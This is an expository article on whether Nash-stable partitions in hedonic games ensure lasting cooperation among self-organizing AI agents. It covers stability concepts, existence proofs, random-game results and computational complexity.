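# Do Nash-stable partitions guarantee stable cooperation among AI agents?

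## Coalitions, hedonic games and Nash stability

Some AI systems consist of several agents that sort themselves into teams, without a person or central program assigning them. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes one that runs machine-learning experiments. Its standard form has nine agents, all running on the same language model, and none starts on a team. The agents post research directions to a shared forum, criticise each other's proposals and vote on whether they have discussed enough. Once a majority votes to stop, one agent writes a list of teams and members, and the others adopt it. In a run to improve the training of a small GPT-style model, the agents formed three teams, for architecture, training schedule and optimizer. If a team goes, say, ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

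Game theorists use a model called a hedonic game to study which agents want to change teams. They call a division into teams Nash-stable if no single agent would rather be on another team. Whether Nash stability at one moment in a run like this means the agents will go on cooperating depends on what the model includes and how well AI agents fit it.

### The model

A coalition is a non-empty group of agents. A partition divides all the agents into coalitions so that each agent belongs to exactly one. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares about nothing else. Aziz and Savani (2016) stress in *Hedonic games* that an agent does not care how the agents outside its coalition group themselves. The agents can be people, robots or software, and researchers have used the model for research teams, coalition governments and task sharing among wireless devices.

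The framework goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Drèze and Greenberg, 1980), which studied economies where a person's utility depends on the goods they consume and the group they belong to. Later work mostly considered only the group. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) gave the theory much of its present form, including the standard notion of Nash stability.

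*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defends the assumption that each agent belongs to a single coalition. It argues that rate limits, compute budgets and the limited amount of text a model can take in keep a language-model agent from contributing to several groups during the same task. The assumption that agents are indifferent to everyone outside their coalition fits real AI systems less well. In AutoScientists, all teams build on one shared best program and read each other's results, so a good optimizer team also helps the architecture team, and a hedonic game is at best an approximation.

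Writing down a hedonic game in full takes a lot of space. With nine agents, each one has 256 possible coalitions to rank. Theorists therefore often work with additively separable games, in which agent $i$ assigns a number $v_i(j)$ to every other agent $j$ and values a coalition $C$ at the sum over its other members:

$$u_i(C) = \sum_{j \in C,\ j \neq i} v_i(j)$$

Being alone is worth 0 because the sum is empty. Peters and Elkind (2015) point out in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* that $n(n-1)$ numbers then describe the whole game, or 72 for nine agents. Preferences are symmetric if every two agents value each other equally, so that $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$. Symmetry greatly affects whether a Nash-stable partition exists.

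This simple sum cannot express overlap between members' skills. A second optimizer specialist may add little to a team that already has one, but in an additively separable game its value does not depend on who else is on the team. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a coalition on its best member at each skill and subtracting a coordination cost that grows with the coalition's size.

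The preferences in a hedonic game are also non-transferable, so one agent cannot pass its satisfaction to another as a payment. Much of cooperative game theory assumes the opposite. Peters (2015), in *Cooperative Games with Transferable Utility*, explains that assumption in terms of money. A coalition earns one amount, and its members can divide it however they like, including with negative payments. Suppose agent A gains 5 from having agent B in its coalition, while B loses 2 by being there. With money, A can pay B 3, which leaves both better off, and B stays. In a hedonic game, B leaves because A cannot compensate it.

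The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* give a reason for this: an agent can rank coalitions but cannot tell by how much it prefers one to another, so compensation makes no sense. That is a little too strong for additively separable games, where numbers do measure how much an agent prefers one coalition to another, but A still has nothing to hand over. A coalition in a hedonic game can even earn money, provided a fixed rule settles the shares in advance. Guo and colleagues, for example, give every member an equal share.

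A Nash deviation is a move by one agent to another existing coalition, or to being alone, that the agent strictly prefers to staying. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent has a Nash deviation. Let $\pi$ be a partition and $\pi(i)$ the coalition that contains agent $i$. Then $\pi$ is Nash-stable if every agent $i$ likes $\pi(i)$ at least as much as $C \cup \{i\}$ for every $C \in \pi \cup \{\emptyset\}$.

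Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, call the agents in this definition myopic. An agent moves only if the move immediately makes it better off, without considering what the others will do next. A language model that plans several steps ahead need not behave this way, and the difference appears even in a very small game.

### A four-agent example

In an example with four agents and symmetric preferences, agents 1 and 2 value each other at 3, and so do agents 3 and 4. Agents in every other pair value each other at 1, and being alone is worth 0.

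In the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, each agent gets 3. If agent 1 moved to the other pair, it would get 1 + 1 = 2, and alone it would get 0. The other three agents face the same payoffs, so no agent gains by moving and the partition is Nash-stable. Its stability margin, the smallest amount by which any agent prefers its present coalition to its best alternative, is 3 − 2 = 1.

The pairing {1,3}, {2,4} is not Nash-stable, because each agent gets only 1 and agent 1 could get 3 + 1 = 4 by joining agents 2 and 4. Theorists sometimes accept an approximately Nash-stable partition, in which no agent can gain more than a stated amount ε by moving. This pairing meets that standard only if ε is at least 3.

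Of the fifteen ways to divide four agents, exactly two are Nash-stable here, the two pairs and a single coalition of all four (the "grand coalition"). In the grand coalition, each agent gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. An agent's only alternative is to be alone and get 0, so the margin is 5. All four agents prefer the grand coalition to the two pairs.

The agents stay in their pairs because the first one to leave would lose by it. If agent 1 joins agents 3 and 4, its payoff drops from 3 to 2, a loss that deters only a myopic agent. Agent 2, now alone, would gain 5 by following, and everyone would end up better off. If agent 1 foresaw this response, it would make the first move and leave the pair, even though the partition is Nash-stable.

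### Who moves, and who can object

Nash stability ignores what the other agents think of a move. An agent can join a coalition whose members don't want it, or leave one whose members need it. The lecture notes call the assumption that the new coalition will accept the agent "quite optimistic". Several related concepts give some of the affected agents a veto, which they use if the move would leave them worse off. A partition is stable under a given concept when no agent can gain from a move that the concept allows.

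| Concept | Who moves | Who can veto the move |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | One agent | Nobody |
| Individual stability | One agent | Any member of the coalition it wants to join |
| Contractual Nash stability | One agent | Any member of the coalition it wants to leave |
| Contractual individual stability | One agent | Any member of either coalition |
| Core stability | A group that forms a new coalition | Any member of the group, since all of them must strictly gain |

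Every extra veto removes possible moves, which makes stability easier to achieve. A Nash-stable partition is therefore both individually stable and contractually Nash-stable, and a partition with either of those two properties is contractually individually stable. None of these implications holds in reverse.

*A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) gives a three-agent game that separates several of the concepts. Agent 1 most prefers being with agent 2, then being alone, then being in a group of all three. Agents 2 and 3 both like the group of three best. In the partition {1,2}, {3}, agent 3 wants to join the pair, but agent 1 objects. The partition is therefore individually stable but not Nash-stable. It is not contractually Nash-stable either, because agent 3 would leave nobody behind who could object. When all three agents are together, agent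 1 wants to leave and be alone. It would not be joining anyone who could refuse it, but agent 2 wants it to stay. That partition is therefore contractually Nash-stable but not individually stable.

Core stability concerns groups instead of single agents. A partition is core-stable if no group can form a coalition that all of its members prefer. Neither core stability nor Nash stability implies the other. In Sung and Dimitrov's game, the partition {1,2}, {3} is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because agent 3 would prefer to join {1,2}. In the four-agent example, the two pairs are Nash-stable but not core-stable, because all four agents would gain by forming the grand coalition.

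The appropriate stability concept for an AI system depends on the rules its designers built into it. In AutoScientists, agents propose on the forum to create, merge, split or rebalance teams, and a change takes effect only if the affected teams endorse it. Among the concepts that consider moves by a single agent, contractual individual stability comes closest to this rule. A set of teams can then persist even though one agent would rather be elsewhere, because the others won't endorse the change. Teams that have stopped changing are therefore not necessarily Nash-stable.

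The fifteen robots in *LLM-Guided Decentralized Exploration with Self-Organizing Robot Teams* (2026) have more freedom to leave. They merge as whole teams but split off one at a time, and a robot that needs to recharge leaves without anyone's permission. Nash stability covers these solo exits but not mergers, such as the one that would take the four agents from two pairs to the grand coalition in one step. The designer of a system that allows both would want to check group moves as well.

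### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that a Nash-stable partition "guarantees stable cooperation" combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that such a partition exists and the agents can reach it, that it stays stable once they do, and that the agents inside each coalition cooperate.

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition, and even where one exists, the agents still have to find it. The usual model is deviation dynamics, in which agents make improving moves one at a time, either until none is left or forever. In the four-agent example, suppose everyone starts alone and agent 1 joins agent 2. Agent 3 can then improve by joining agent 4, which gives it 3, or by joining the pair, which gives it 2. If it joins agent 4, the process stops at two pairs, with 3 for everyone. If it joins the pair and agent 4 follows, all four get 5. The greedier choice leads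 to the poorer result here, and a designer cannot tell from existence alone which stable partition the agents will reach.

A Nash-stable partition can become unstable when preferences change, because the definition holds preferences fixed. The exploring robots have a desired team size of 5 while they explore and 1 when they need to recharge, so a team that suits a robot while it explores no longer suits it when its battery runs low. In the four-agent example, if agent 1 comes to value agents 3 and 4 at 1.6 each instead of 1, joining them is worth 3.2, more than the 3 it gets from agent 2, so it leaves. Each value rose by only 0.6, but the total rise of 1.2 exceeds the margin of 1 by which agent 1 had preferred to stay.

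Lasting teams may also not be the right goal for a designer. When Gao and colleagues let their agents form initial teams and then froze them, the system did slightly worse on the GPT training task than when agents could regroup (an error of 0.9806 against 0.9777). This is a small gap on a single task, but it is consistent with the system's purpose, which is to move effort away from research directions that have stopped producing improvements.

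The definition supports the claim about cooperation least. A hedonic game specifies preferences over who is in a group, but not what the members do once they are in it. Cooperative game theory in general omits this kind of detail. Peters notes that it leaves out strategies and describes what each coalition can earn by cooperating, assuming that the players can make binding agreements. It is often doubtful whether AI agents can make such agreements.

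Suppose agent 1 stops doing its share of the work in the pair {1,2} and relies on what agent 2 produces. Agent 1 has no reason to leave, and may like the pair better than before. If agent 2 notices and comes to value agent 1 at less than 2, it moves to the other pair. If it doesn't notice, the partition remains Nash-stable even though agent 2 does all the work.

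## Proofs about when a Nash-stable partition exists

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition, even with only two agents. In the run-and-chase example, which Bullinger and Kraiczy use to show how demanding Nash stability is, Alice wants to be alone and Bob wants to be with Alice. If they are apart, Bob joins Alice, and if they are together, Alice leaves. These are the only two possible partitions, so none is Nash-stable and the agents keep deviating forever.

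Alice values Bob at −1, and Bob values Alice at 1. AI agents could easily have preferences like these. For example, a coding agent may work faster alone, while an agent that checks code has nothing to do unless it shares a team with a coder. Any proof that a Nash-stable partition exists has to assume something that rules this game out.

### Symmetric preferences

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that symmetry is enough: every additively separable game with symmetric preferences has a Nash-stable partition. The proof rests on a potential function, a single number for each partition that rises with every Nash deviation. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, gives a short version. Let $v_{ij}$ be the value that agents $i$ and $j$ place on each other. The potential adds up these values over all pairs that share a coalition:

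$$P(\pi) = \sum_{C \in \pi} \ \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq C} v_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} u_i(\pi(i))$$

The factor of one half appears because the sum of utilities counts each pair twice, once for each member.

Now suppose agent $i$ leaves coalition $S$ and joins coalition $T$. Pairs that don't include $i$ stay as they were. The potential loses $i$'s pairs in $S$, which add up to its old utility, and gains $i$'s pairs in $T$, which add up to its new utility. If $\pi'$ is the partition after the move, then

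$$P(\pi') - P(\pi) = u_i(T \cup \{i\}) - u_i(S)$$

The right-hand side is agent $i$'s gain from moving, so the potential rises by exactly that amount. Since there are finitely many partitions, one of them has the highest potential. That partition is Nash-stable, because any move that benefited an agent would raise the potential above its maximum.

The same equation shows that the agents will reach a Nash-stable partition on their own. Each improving move raises the potential, so the agents can never return to a partition they have left. Because the number of partitions is finite, they eventually stop, though the number of moves can be enormous.

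In the four-agent example, where {1,2} and {3,4} are worth 3 and every other pair is worth 1, the partition into those two pairs has a potential of 3 + 3 = 6. The grand coalition has a potential of 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. If agent 1 leaves its pair to join agents 3 and 4, its value falls by 1, and the potential drops from 6 to 5. The two pairs are thus a local peak, which agents can't leave by improving moves even though the grand coalition has a higher potential.

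The peak the agents reach can depend on the order in which they move. Suppose they start from the unstable pairing {1,3}, {2,4}, with a potential of 2, and agent 1 moves to join agents 2 and 4. It gains 3, and the potential rises to 5. If agent 3, now alone, moves next, it joins the other three and gains 5, forming the grand coalition with a potential of 10. If agent 4 moves next instead, it joins agent 3 and gains 1, forming the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} with a potential of 6.

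### Where the proof needs symmetry

Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, write the proof in terms of total utility, which makes it easy to see where symmetry comes in. When agent $a$ moves from $S$ to $T$, total utility changes by

$$\underbrace{u_a(T \cup \{a\}) - u_a(S)}_{\text{the mover's gain}} + \sum_{b \in T} v_b(a) - \sum_{b \in S \setminus \{a\}} v_b(a)$$

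The last two sums measure the effect on the other agents, since those in $T$ now have $a$ with them and those in $S$ no longer do. Under symmetry, $v_b(a)$ equals $v_a(b)$, so the two sums together equal the mover's gain, and total utility rises by twice that gain. Without symmetry, the other agents can lose as much as the mover gains, or more.

In run-and-chase, Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 1 when he joins her, and the reverse happens when she leaves, so total utility stays at 0. No other potential function would work either, because it would have to rise with each move, and two moves bring the agents back to where they started.

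A Nash-stable partition may not exist even when agents agree on whether they like each other. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, reports that Bogomolnaia and Jackson found an additively separable game in which no agent dislikes an agent that likes it, but which has no individually stable partition and hence no Nash-stable one.

Differences of scale, on the other hand, do no harm. If one agent scores its partners out of 10 and another out of 100, multiplying all of the first agent's values by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged. A Nash-stable partition therefore exists whenever some rescaling of this kind makes the values symmetric. (Later work also covers preferences that are only nearly symmetric.)

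### Other classes of game

The guarantee holds in several other classes of game, though sometimes for a trivial reason.

| Class of game | Always has a Nash-stable partition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable, any values | No | Run-and-chase |
| Additively separable, symmetric | Yes | Potential function |
| Additively separable, no negative values | Yes | All agents together |
| Additively separable, no positive values | Yes | Every agent alone |
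| Subset-neutral | Yes | Potential function |
| All agents rank coalitions alike | No | Three-agent example below |
| Fractional, no negative values | Yes | All agents together |
| Fractional, symmetric, any values | No | Four-agent example below |

If no agent dislikes any other, the grand coalition is Nash-stable, because an agent's only alternative is to be alone and get 0. If no agent likes any other, the partition in which every agent is alone is Nash-stable. Gairing and Savani (2015) therefore point out in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* that the interesting games have both positive and negative values.

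A grand coalition is of little use to a designer who wants several teams, and a limit on team size can rule it out. Under such a limit, a Nash-stable partition may not exist even if no value is negative. For example, no partition is Nash-stable when three agents can form teams of at most two, agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, agent 2 values agent 3 at 1, agent 3 values agent 1 at 1, and all other values are 0. If agents 1 and 2 are together, agent 2 leaves for agent 3. Agent 3 then leaves for agent 1, and agent 1 leaves for agent 2, which restores the original partition.

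Symmetric games, by contrast, are still guaranteed to have a Nash-stable partition under both minimum and maximum team sizes, provided that agents may not make moves that break the limits. Bullinger and colleagues proved this with the same argument as before, applied only to the partitions that the limits allow.

**Subset-neutral games.** Suksompong extended the potential argument beyond sums over pairs. A subset-neutral game assigns a number $w(D)$ to every group $D$ of agents, and an agent's value for a coalition is the sum of $w(D)$ over all groups inside the coalition that include the agent. In Suksompong's example, a police officer works on different cases with different teams from the same subdivision, and the officer's value for the subdivision is the sum of those teams' values.

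The potential is the sum of $w(D)$ over all groups $D$ whose members share a coalition. When an agent moves, only groups that include it enter or leave this sum, so the potential again rises by exactly the mover's gain. Symmetric additively separable games are the special case where $w(D) = 0$ for every group of more than two agents.

Subset-neutral games can describe overlapping skills, which additively separable games can't. Suppose agents A and B both specialize in optimizers and agent C works on architecture. Let each specialist's pair with C be worth 2, the group of all three −2, and every other group 0. C then gets 2 with one specialist and 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 with both, so the second specialist adds nothing for C.

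However, all agents must use the same numbers $w(D)$. Suksompong also showed that if each agent may have its own numbers, this form covers every hedonic game, including run-and-chase. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the members of each group placing the same value on it.

**A shared ranking of coalitions.** It might seem that agents who agree completely about which coalitions are better would always find a stable partition. Suksompong gives a counterexample with three agents, all of whom rank the coalitions in this order, from best to worst:

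{1,2}, {1}, {2}, {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {3}

When agent 3 is alone, it wants to join somebody, because {3} ranks last. When it is with agent 1, agent 2 or both, one of them would rather be alone. This is another case of run-and-chase, in which the other agents avoid a weak one. Splitting a coalition's earnings equally produces such a ranking, because every member receives the same amount and judges the coalition by that amount.

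In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's value for a coalition is the sum of its values for the other members, divided by the total number of members, including itself. This average suits agents that care about the typical quality of their teammates.

*The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) reports the known result that a Nash-stable partition always exists if no value is negative, but may not exist if some are. Symmetric games with only the values 0 and 1 therefore always have one. But even in some of these games, agents who always make their best available move can cycle through the same partitions forever without reaching a stable one.

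Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, showed that symmetry alone isn't enough here, using a game with four agents. Agent 1 has a value of 1 with everyone. Agent 4 has a value of 3 with agent 2 and with agent 3, and agents 2 and 3 have a value of −5 with each other. Since agents 2 and 3 always get less than 0 when they are together, they separate. What remains includes this cycle:

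1. In {1,2}, {3,4}, agent 1 gets 1/2. It joins agents 3 and 4 and gets 2/3.
2. In {2}, {1,3,4}, agent 4 gets 4/3. It leaves for agent 2 and gets 3/2.
3. In {1,3}, {2,4}, agent 1 gets 1/2. It joins agents 2 and 4 and gets 2/3.
4. In {3}, {1,2,4}, agent 4 gets 4/3. It leaves for agent 3 and gets 3/2, which restores the first partition.

Agent 1 keeps following agent 4, and agent 4 keeps leaving because agent 1 lowers its average. The potential argument fails because a newcomer changes the coalition's size and therefore every member's average. When agent 1 makes its first move, it gains 1/6, but the other three agents lose a total of 5/6. If the agents used sums instead of averages, the partition {1,2,4}, {3} would be Nash-stable with the same numbers.

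Brandl and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric additively separable game has a core-stable partition. The theorem concerns Nash stability, and Suksompong cites work showing that symmetric games can lack a core-stable partition.

### Random games

Counterexamples show that a Nash-stable partition can fail to exist. Bullinger and Kraiczy studied how often this happens by drawing each agent's value for each other agent independently at random. In their main case, the values are uniform between −1 and 1, so an agent is as likely to dislike another agent as to like it. They proved that the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists tends to 0 as the number of agents grows.

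The proof bounds the expected number of Nash-stable partitions of $n$ agents into $k$ coalitions. A given partition is Nash-stable only if every agent likes its own coalition at least as much as each of the other $k-1$. The probability of this is roughly $1/k$ for one agent, and Bullinger and Kraiczy showed that it is at most $(1/k)^n$ for all $n$ agents at once. There are at most $k^n/k!$ such partitions, so the expected number that are Nash-stable is at most $1/k!$.

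That is tiny when $k$ is large but not when there are only a few coalitions. For those cases the proof uses the fact that an agent can also leave to be alone. Being alone beats all $k$ coalitions with probability $(1/2)^k$, and this multiplies the bound by $(1 - (1/2)^k)^n$, which shrinks quickly as agents are added if $k$ is small. (Partitions in which some agents are already alone need a separate calculation.)

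The result depends heavily on the values being centred on zero. If they are uniform between $a$ and $b$ with a positive mean, the grand coalition is Nash-stable with a probability that tends to 1. An agent's utility in the grand coalition is a sum of $n-1$ random values, and with many agents the positive mean outweighs the random variation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a sum strays from its mean, gives

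$$\Pr(\text{some agent has negative utility}) \le n \exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)(a+b)^2}{2(b-a)^2}\right)$$

The paper prints this exponent with $(b-a)$ in place of $(b-a)^2$. The slip doesn't affect the limit, but it changes how many agents are needed to bring the bound below a given level. For values between −0.5 and 1, the correct bound falls below 5% at 145 agents, while the printed one does at 92.

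These results are about very large numbers of agents, but teams of AI agents are often small. With nine agents and the same range of values, the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. A normal approximation suggests that the grand coalition would be Nash-stable in roughly 60% of such games.

Independent values are also unrealistic, because most agents probably value a capable agent highly, and two agents that work well together probably both benefit. The theorem is best read as evidence that Nash stability is hard to get when preferences have no structure, not as a forecast for any particular system.

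### What consent rules buy

In run-and-chase, a stable partition exists if agents can veto either joining or leaving. If Alice can refuse to let Bob join her, the partition that keeps them apart is stable. A veto over leaving instead lets Bob keep Alice with him, which makes the partition with both of them together stable but leaves Alice with a utility of −1.

In general, one kind of veto doesn't guarantee a stable partition, since some games have no individually stable partition and some have no contractually Nash-stable one. With both vetoes, a stable partition always exists, even without symmetry. A move that nobody vetoes helps the mover and harms no one else, so it raises total utility. As Bullinger and colleagues observe, a partition with the highest total utility therefore allows no such move.

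Consent also makes a large difference in random games. For values between −1 and 1, where Nash-stable partitions almost never exist among many agents, Bullinger and Kraiczy give an efficient algorithm that almost always finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash-stable. It has three stages:

1. It splits the agents into twenty sets. Within each set it forms small groups in which all members value each other at 1/2 or more.
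2. It merges groups from different sets, one from each, if the merger costs no member much utility.
3. It adds each leftover agent to a different merged coalition, choosing one where the agent gets positive utility.

The first stage gives the agents enough utility that they don't want to be alone. The second makes the coalitions large enough that each almost certainly contains someone who would object to any given newcomer. Each agent also has at least one teammate who would object to its leaving. Many agents may still want to move, but these objections will block them.

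The size of the coalitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so they look more like teams than the grand coalition does. But the proof's lower bound on the utility of an agent placed in the first two stages becomes positive only above $16^{10}$ agents, or about a trillion. The algorithm may well work with far fewer agents, but the theorem doesn't show this.

These rules can keep agents in coalitions they want to leave. Gairing and Savani give an example with six players, *a* to *f*, and symmetric preferences. In the partition {a,b,d}, {c,e,f}, two players want to move. Player *c* has a utility of −1 and would rather be alone, but *f* wants it to stay. Player *e* would rather join the other coalition, but one of that coalition's members objects. The partition is therefore contractually individually stable. The same game also has a Nash-stable partition, {a,b,d,e,f}, {c}.

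Voting rules are a compromise between letting agents move freely and requiring unanimous consent. In Gairing and Savani's example, *c* could leave if the approval of half of the affected teammates were enough, and *e* could switch if the approval of two-thirds of the affected members of its new coalition were enough. In symmetric games, stable partitions exist under all these rules, because every permitted move is a Nash deviation and so raises the potential. Without symmetry, majority rules don't guarantee a stable partition. In *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023) constructed games that have none under these rules.

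Even two vetoes may not guarantee a stable partition if teams have a minimum size. Suppose four agents must form teams of two or three, so the only option is two pairs. One agent, the star, has a value of 1 with each of the other three, who have a value of 0 with each other. Either agent in the pair without the star would gain by joining the star's team. The star would gain too, and nobody would lose, so nobody would veto the move. But the move would leave a team of one, which is below the minimum.

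Bullinger and colleagues show that games like this have no stable partition if agents may leave a team that then becomes too small. If the rules forbid such exits, a stable partition exists. The designer of a system with minimum team sizes therefore has to decide whether an agent may leave a team that can't continue without it.

### Which conditions AI agents might meet

Symmetry is plausible when agents value each other based on a property of the pair. Brandl and colleagues give the example of political parties, where two people value each other by how close their opinions are, which is the same for both. AI agents that team up because they have similar data or related tasks could also value each other symmetrically.

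Suksompong proved that a Nash-stable partition also always exists when agents care only about the size of their team and agree on which sizes are best. Interchangeable agents, such as nine copies of a model with the same instructions, may meet both conditions.

Agents that divide up the work are less likely to have symmetric preferences. A weak agent usually gains more from a strong partner than the strong one does, and a checker may need a coder who can work without it. This can happen even when every agent runs on the same model, since the agents can still have different roles.

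A designer can also create symmetry with payments. Hasan does this for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A coordinator arranges payments so that both participants in each pair within a coalition get the same net benefit, even if the training results aren't symmetric. The payments depend only on who is in the coalition, so this is still a hedonic game, and the potential argument applies.

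Hasan tested the method on five small instances, each with four participants training an image classifier. In all five, it led to a Nash-stable partition with the highest total benefit, based on the coalitions' estimated values. When the participants instead split the surplus equally, three of the five instances had no Nash-stable partition. The test is very small, but it shows that the sharing rule can determine whether a Nash-stable partition exists.

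The coordinator must be able to afford the payments in every coalition that might form, and the number of possible coalitions doubles with each added participant. Badly chosen payments can also stabilize the wrong partition. In one of Hasan's examples, two participants would produce a large surplus together, but the payment rule gives each −1 for cooperating. The only Nash-stable partition therefore keeps them apart, and the lost surplus can be arbitrarily large. The method also assumes that participants choose their coalition by the payment. If a language-model agent picks its teammates for other reasons, symmetric payments don't make its preferences symmetric.

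A reward based on the whole system's result also avoids the problem. If all agents care only about that result, a move that benefits one benefits them all, so the best partition is Nash-stable even without symmetry between pairs. This is not strictly a hedonic game, because each agent now cares about what happens in other teams. Rewarding each team for its own result and splitting the reward equally among its members, by contrast, can bring run-and-chase back.

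## Proofs about how hard a Nash-stable partition is to find and reach

Even when a Nash-stable partition exists, a designer may be unable to find it in a reasonable time, and agents that move one at a time may never reach it. Theorists distinguish three tasks: checking whether a given partition is Nash-stable, deciding whether a game has any Nash-stable partition, and finding one.

Checking whether a partition is Nash-stable is easy. Each agent compares its own coalition with every other coalition and with being alone, so nine agents in three teams make 27 comparisons. In an additively separable game, a computer can calculate all the payoffs in one pass through the 72 values the agents assign to one another. Peters and Elkind point out that checking is often much harder for concepts based on group moves, such as core stability. Nine agents can form 511 groups, and twenty can form over a million.

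### Deciding whether one exists

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. The question of whether a game has a Nash-stable partition is in NP, because the partition itself is the evidence. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete question has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

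*NP-completeness in hedonic games* (Ballester, 2004) showed that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, even when agents care only about the size of their coalition. In the hard cases, agents disagree about which sizes are best.

In 2010, Sung and Dimitrov proved that the question is also NP-complete for additively separable games, even if all the values are small whole numbers. Peters and Elkind later proved that it is NP-complete whenever agents can rank their friends in any order and can dislike enemies enough to prefer, for example, being alone to being with one friend and one enemy. This holds even if each agent has at most three friends. Additively separable games, fractional games and games in which an agent judges a coalition by its worst member all allow such preferences.

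Brandt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete even when agents can express only two values, such as 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Peters and Elkind had hoped that the problem might get easier if agents could express only a few levels of liking.

### A reduction built on run-and-chase

Brandt and colleagues' proof turns an NP-complete puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets into a hedonic game. Given some elements and a list of triples, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. If the elements are 1 to 6 and the triples are {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, the first and last triples do.

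The game has these agents:

- **Teams.** Each triple has a team of four, with one agent for each of its elements and a captain. Teammates value each other at 1.
- **Spares.** Each element has one spare fewer than the number of triples that contain it. A spare and any team agent for the same element value each other at 1.
- **A loner.** Every spare values the loner at 1.

All other values are −1, so the loner dislikes everyone. A spare and the loner on their own would play run-and-chase.

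In a Nash-stable partition, the loner must be alone. Every spare must then get at least 1 in its coalition, or it would join the loner. Only the team agents for its element can give it that much, so the spares of each element occupy all but one of those agents. The remaining team agent is free to stay with its team.

An agent with a spare gets 1, but if its captain and a free teammate are together, it can get at least 2 by rejoining them. Each team is therefore either complete or has lost all three of its element agents to spares. The complete teams contain every element exactly once, so their triples solve the puzzle.

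In the example, elements 2, 3 and 4 have one spare each. Each spare can pair with one of the three element agents of the middle triple, whose captain stays alone. The other two teams are complete, and none of the 16 agents wants to move.

Now suppose the triples are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1}. Any two of them overlap, so the puzzle has no solution. Elements 2, 4 and 6 each appear in only one triple and have no spares, so every team keeps a free agent. Any teammate that pairs up with a spare will want to go back. The abandoned spare then joins the loner, the loner leaves, and the chase starts again. This game also has 16 agents but no Nash-stable partition.

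A fast method that could always tell these two kinds of game apart would also solve every puzzle of this kind. Other proofs use different unstable games as building blocks. Peters and Elkind use groups of nine agents that have no stable partition on their own and can become stable only with the help of agents outside the group.

### Finding one when preferences are symmetric

An additively separable game with symmetric preferences always has a Nash-stable partition, but finding one can still be hard. Gairing and Savani proved that the task is PLS-complete.

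In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, every candidate solution has a score, and a computer can quickly find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. The goal is a solution that no neighbour beats. Here the candidates are partitions, the score is the potential function, and two partitions are neighbours if they differ by one agent's move. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem could be used to solve every PLS problem quickly. Gairing and Savani note that such a method would also settle several long-open questions, which is why researchers doubt that one exists.

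Gairing and Savani's proof starts from a game that earlier work had shown to be PLS-complete, in which each agent must join one of two parties. A hedonic game allows any number of coalitions, so they add two agents that act as magnets. Suppose there are ten ordinary agents, and the values between them, ignoring sign, add up to 99. Each ordinary agent and each magnet value each other at 100, and the magnets value each other at −1,001.

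The magnets separate, because the ten ordinary agents are worth at most 1,000 to a magnet. Every ordinary agent joins a magnet, because it can get at most 99 without one. Both magnets are worth the same to it, so it chooses between them based only on the original values. The Nash-stable partitions of the new game therefore match the stable outcomes of the two-party game exactly.

This result applies to any method of finding a stable partition, including methods that don't follow the agents' moves. Brandt and colleagues constructed symmetric games in which the number of improving moves agents make before reaching a stable partition can grow exponentially with the number of agents. But the largest values in these games roughly double with every five agents added, and agents in practice are unlikely to have values like that.

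### When the difficulty disappears

If the values are symmetric whole numbers between $-W$ and $W$, improving moves end reasonably soon. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, so the potential lies between $-W n(n-1)/2$ and $W n(n-1)/2$. Each move raises it by at least 1, which means that there can be at most

$$W \cdot n(n-1)$$

moves. For 20 agents and $W = 10$, this is 3,800, or half as many if everyone starts alone, where the potential is 0. A computer can simulate that many moves almost instantly.

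If the values aren't whole numbers, agents can agree to move only when they gain more than some amount ε. They then stop after fewer than $W \cdot n(n-1)/\varepsilon$ moves, at an approximately Nash-stable partition. With 20 agents, $W = 10$ and ε = 0.5, the limit is 7,600 moves.

Without symmetry, small values alone don't limit the number of improving moves, because the moves may cycle. Even when all values are 1 or −1, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. But with these values, if a consent rule lets a coalition's members veto newcomers, Brandt and colleagues' bound implies that improving moves always end within $5n(n-1)/2$ steps, or 950 for 20 agents.

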